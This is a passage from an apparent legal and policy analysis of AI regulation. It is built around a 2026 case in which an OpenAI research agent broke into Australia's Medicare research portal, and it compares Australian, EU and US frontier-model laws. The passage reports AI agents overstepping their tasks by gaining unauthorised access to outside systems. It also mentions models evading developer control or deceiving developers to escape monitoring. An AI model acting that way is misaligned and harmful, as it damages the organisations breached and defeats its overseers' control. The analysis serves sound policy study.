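The direct harm was small. Researchers mostly use the portal for aggregated figures, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), and OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. Similar incidents occurred that summer. The law firm Sparke Helmore describes a July case in which an OpenAI agent compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and three in which an Anthropic model got into outside organisations.

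OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

OpenAI first wrote to the agency 83 days after the breach. It had no record of the incident for up to 54 of those days, and then took at least 29 more to make contact.

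Several Australian laws dealt with parts of this, but none of them fitted well:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Bearing on the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code, sections 477.2 and 478.1 | Any person or company | Not to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, or unauthorised changes to data | Could cover OpenAI, if a prosecutor could prove the necessary intention and knowledge |
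| Privacy Act, security and breach rules | Organisations that hold personal information | Reasonable steps to protect the information, and an assessment of suspected breaches | For the portal, bound Services Australia |
| Privacy Act, right to sue | Anyone who seriously invades another person's privacy | Compensation, if the invasion was intentional or reckless | No known victim |
| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Larger businesses and some infrastructure operators | A report within 72 hours of paying a ransom | No ransom |

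The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) cites the ransom rule as evidence that cyber reporting is now compulsory in Australia. But the duty to report falls on the organisation that pays the ransom, not on a company whose own AI agent breaks into someone else's system. No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to tell the government anything.

The criminal offences come closest to applying, but lawyers doubt that they would work. Under section 478.1, a prosecutor must prove that someone intended to cause the access and knew that they had no authority. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot hold an intention. The prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intention, which is very difficult if the agent did something that nobody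 directed or foresaw. Sparke Helmore took a similar view of the July incidents and added that evidence could be hard to collect when the conduct crosses borders.

The code does attribute intention to a company if its board or a senior manager authorised the conduct, even by implication, or if the company had a culture that tolerated or led to the offence. A prosecutor might argue that running agents on the open internet without normal safeguards amounts to such a culture. Dana McKay of RMIT University gave that argument some support when she objected to the word "misaligned" on the grounds that developers program these models to overcome obstacles. But section 478.1 requires intention, and foreseeing that an agent might break in somewhere is closer to recklessness.

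Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thought Australia should prosecute anyway. He said OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That is a good argument that the company was careless, but the offence does not punish carelessness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the Guardian reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties.

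The clearest legal duties therefore fell on the organisation that the agent had broken into. If personal information had been at risk, Services Australia would have had 30 days to assess the breach. Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to an audit finding reported in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The agency also had little power to demand answers. Its 2022 plans for breaches at other organisations stated that it had no legal authority to compel them to share information, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

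Sector laws like those in Colorado or the EU would not have helped with the breach, even though it involved a health agency and a health topic. Researching medical spending does not decide anyone's access to care, and working on that subject does not make the agent a medical device. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so there was no customer it had to give documents to.

### What Australia decided to do

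In April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) still planned to keep "established laws" as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. After the breach, it commissioned a review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient, and what AI companies should have to report.

Ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not publish its findings. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, because a developer has a reason to look less carefully for problems if it expects its reports to be used against it. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown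 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't rapidly notify the government of cyber incidents. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

One option is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. If someone acting for a company bribes a foreign official for its benefit, prosecutors don't have to show that the board knew. The company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

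Under that approach, OpenAI's liability for the Medicare breach would depend on how it supervised its agents rather than on what it intended. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But "reasonable steps" would mean little until a regulator or court had decided how closely a developer must watch thousands of research agents. The offence as described also names only the developer, but an employer that gives an agent access to its network and ignores the developer's warnings may be the one that failed to take reasonable steps.

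OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has since apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. As of December 2026, Australian law does not require those measures.

### What the frontier laws add

Four frontier laws elsewhere already impose duties on the developers of very powerful models:

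| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
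| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit as the first that a US state has required of these companies. The audit could matter more than the published frameworks because an outsider would check the developer's own account of its safety.

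California's law covers two of the risks that sector law misses entirely. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages such risks when it uses a model internally. It must also send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of that internal use, normally every three months. Sector laws have no equivalent because they regulate products someone sells or decisions someone makes.

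The EU's duties cover a wider range of harm. A systemic risk can involve public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if it arises from the model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU's frontier rules therefore cover covert persuasion, for which California's definition has no category.

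The reporting rules probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, even though it seems to fit the description above. Most kinds of critical safety incident under California's law require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Property damage counts as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count as a critical safety incident, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the Medicare breach, an agent took some statistics from a government portal, which does not obviously meet any of these conditions.

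The EU's rules have similar limits. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Its duties also apply only to models on the EU market, and OpenAI's agent ran on a model that was not public. A developer has to assess some risks before release, but a model it uses only for internal work can fall outside the rules if that work isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect.

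If both state deadlines had applied and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit and by 27 August under California's 15-day limit. It actually wrote on 10 September. But the earlier reports would have gone to officials in New York and California, who don't run any Australian portals. A short reporting deadline also doesn't reduce the weeks that can pass before a developer notices a breach. In the Medicare case, that may have been the longer delay, so a duty to monitor internal agents would have been more useful than a faster report.

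The frontier laws leave nearly all individual decisions to sector law. If a model lowered women's chances of an interview at thousands of employers, that would be a serious injustice, but not a catastrophic risk under California's definition, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The EU might treat bias on that scale as a risk to fundamental rights, but any notices or explanations for the 190 applicants whom one recruiter rejected would still come from other rules. The frontier laws also don't cover developers below their thresholds, even though a small model can rank job applicants well.

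### Regulate uses, models or developers

Scholars have argued since 2023 about which of these triggers the law should mainly rely on. In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wanted the law to focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model. They were responding to a draft of the AI Act that would have put high-risk duties on the developer of a general model because someone could use the model for a high-risk purpose. The developer would then have had to manage the risks of every such use, from credit scoring to exam marking. The three scholars considered this close to impossible and thought only the largest companies could afford to try.

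They still wanted developers to be transparent, and thought that rules against discrimination could apply to them, since bias can come from the training data. The European Commission's paragraph 12 brings back part of the problem they described, because it would make an assistant high-risk for every listed use that its developer failed to exclude.

*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues more generally that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters. A model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether the sender plans to advertise shoes or steal passwords. The text may be identical in both cases, and the danger comes from the link and the list of recipients, which the model may never process. The same reasoning applies to the assistant that shortlists applicants, since the same ten names may be a harmless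 suggestion in one office but lead another to reject the other 190 applicants.

The Medicare breach supports this argument in one respect, because a human attacker could also have used the portal's weakness, and repairing it protects against both people and AI agents. But the argument assumes that somebody other than the developer controls the context in which the model is used. Here OpenAI wrote the task, ran the agent and chose the safeguards, so a law aimed at downstream users would have applied to nobody. Defending every target is also a much larger job than supervising the agent, and Services Australia cannot be expected to prepare for each company's experiments.

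Those who want to regulate models start from what the models can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gives three reasons for this approach: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and copies can spread beyond anyone's control. Each is a reason to test models before release. A threshold based on computing power is also practical, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, long before anyone can list the model's uses.

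Computing power is still an imperfect measure of danger. A developer can improve a model after training, or let it work longer on each problem, without using much more computing power in training. Better methods also let later models match earlier ones with less computing power. A fixed threshold therefore covers harmless models and misses capable ones. Testing a model alone is also a poor way to find bias in hiring, because a bare prompt would have missed the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic prompts.

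Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticised the Texas bill described in the first section, proposed instead in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the largest developers be regulated as entities, much as financial regulators supervise a whole bank and not just each loan. A company might come under the rules if it spends heavily on AI research and development. The regulator would look at how it trains models, guards them against theft, uses them internally and responds to warning signs.

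The best argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that a company can do dangerous things with a model it never releases. It may also run several versions at once, change them weekly and use them to help build the next one, so it is hard to say which "model" a rule should cover. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups. Critics can answer that a small company might build something dangerous cheaply, or that a model might cause harm after its developer has given it away. A revenue threshold may also miss a well-funded laboratory that has no product and almost no revenue. A model-based trigger can back up the entity-based one in these cases, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the two can be combined. California in effect combines them by using both computing power and revenue as criteria.

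The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst (2026) analyse how the EU's AI Act combines a product safety law for systems with particular uses with a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. A provider of a high-risk system has to know what the system is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model has duties because the model has no single purpose. A chat assistant falls under both sets of rules, which is why the dispute over paragraph 12 is so difficult. The dispute is about how far the product rules should apply to a model once it is built into a product that can do almost anything.

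None of the three triggers is a good substitute for the others. An employer's decision about an applicant needs a law about uses, because only the employer knows how the assistant's answer affected the decision. Testing for dangerous knowledge that anyone could extract from a downloaded model needs to happen before release, while the developer can still withhold the model. In the Medicare breach, the decisive fact was the developer's supervision of its own agents, and a regulator could have learned little about that from the model's size or intended purpose. One case isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence against relying only on laws about uses.

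### How quickly the rules can change

Supporters of sector law can reply that legislators could update it to cover new risks. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

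The list omits private renting, but the Commission could probably add software that chooses between tenants, because the list already has an area for essential private services and the Act's recitals describe housing as an essential service. The Commission could not use the same power to add "agents that exceed their task", because that describes a type of failure rather than a use.

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas. Only legislation can add new areas or bans. The Commission has more freedom over frontier models, since it can change the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations without legislation.

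In the US, legislatures often set a broad rule and leave an agency to fill in the details. To make a binding rule, the agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and explain its final version. Guidance is faster because it binds nobody. The times vary a great deal:

| Change | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU proposes the AI Act and begins to apply its hiring and credit duties | April 2021 | December 2027, if nothing moves again | More than six and a half years |
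| New York City passes Local Law 144 and begins to enforce it | November 2021 | July 2023 | About 20 months |
| The EU proposes the AI Omnibus and puts it into force | November 2025 | July 2026 | About eight months |
| Colorado files draft ADMT rules and adopts them | 11 August 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 100 days |
| The FDA replaces its new guidance on clinicians' software | 6 January 2026 | 29 January 2026 | 23 days |

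For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The EU's amendment took eight months, which shows that legislators can act within a single generation of models, but its most urgent purpose was to postpone the high-risk duties. Colorado's 100 days were also quick, but the attorney general could start only after the legislature had replaced the whole act, and a court order still blocks enforcement.

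Changing rules quickly has drawbacks. A company that builds a hiring product needs the rules to stay the same long enough to test it. Quick changes are also easy to reverse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on complex credit algorithms in a single day. Nor does a faster process necessarily mean more protection. The FDA issued its January guidance without asking for comments, and that guidance relaxed the agency's approach.

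Laws that attach a duty to a decision need less updating for new models than laws that define the tools they cover. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, whatever method they used, so it applied to language models without amendment. New York City's law covers only tools whose output takes a certain form and carries a certain weight in the decision, so a tool that writes a prose summary can fall outside it.

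That approach can't be copied for risks that involve no decision about a person. Frontier laws have to describe the technology, and their numerical thresholds will become outdated. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.
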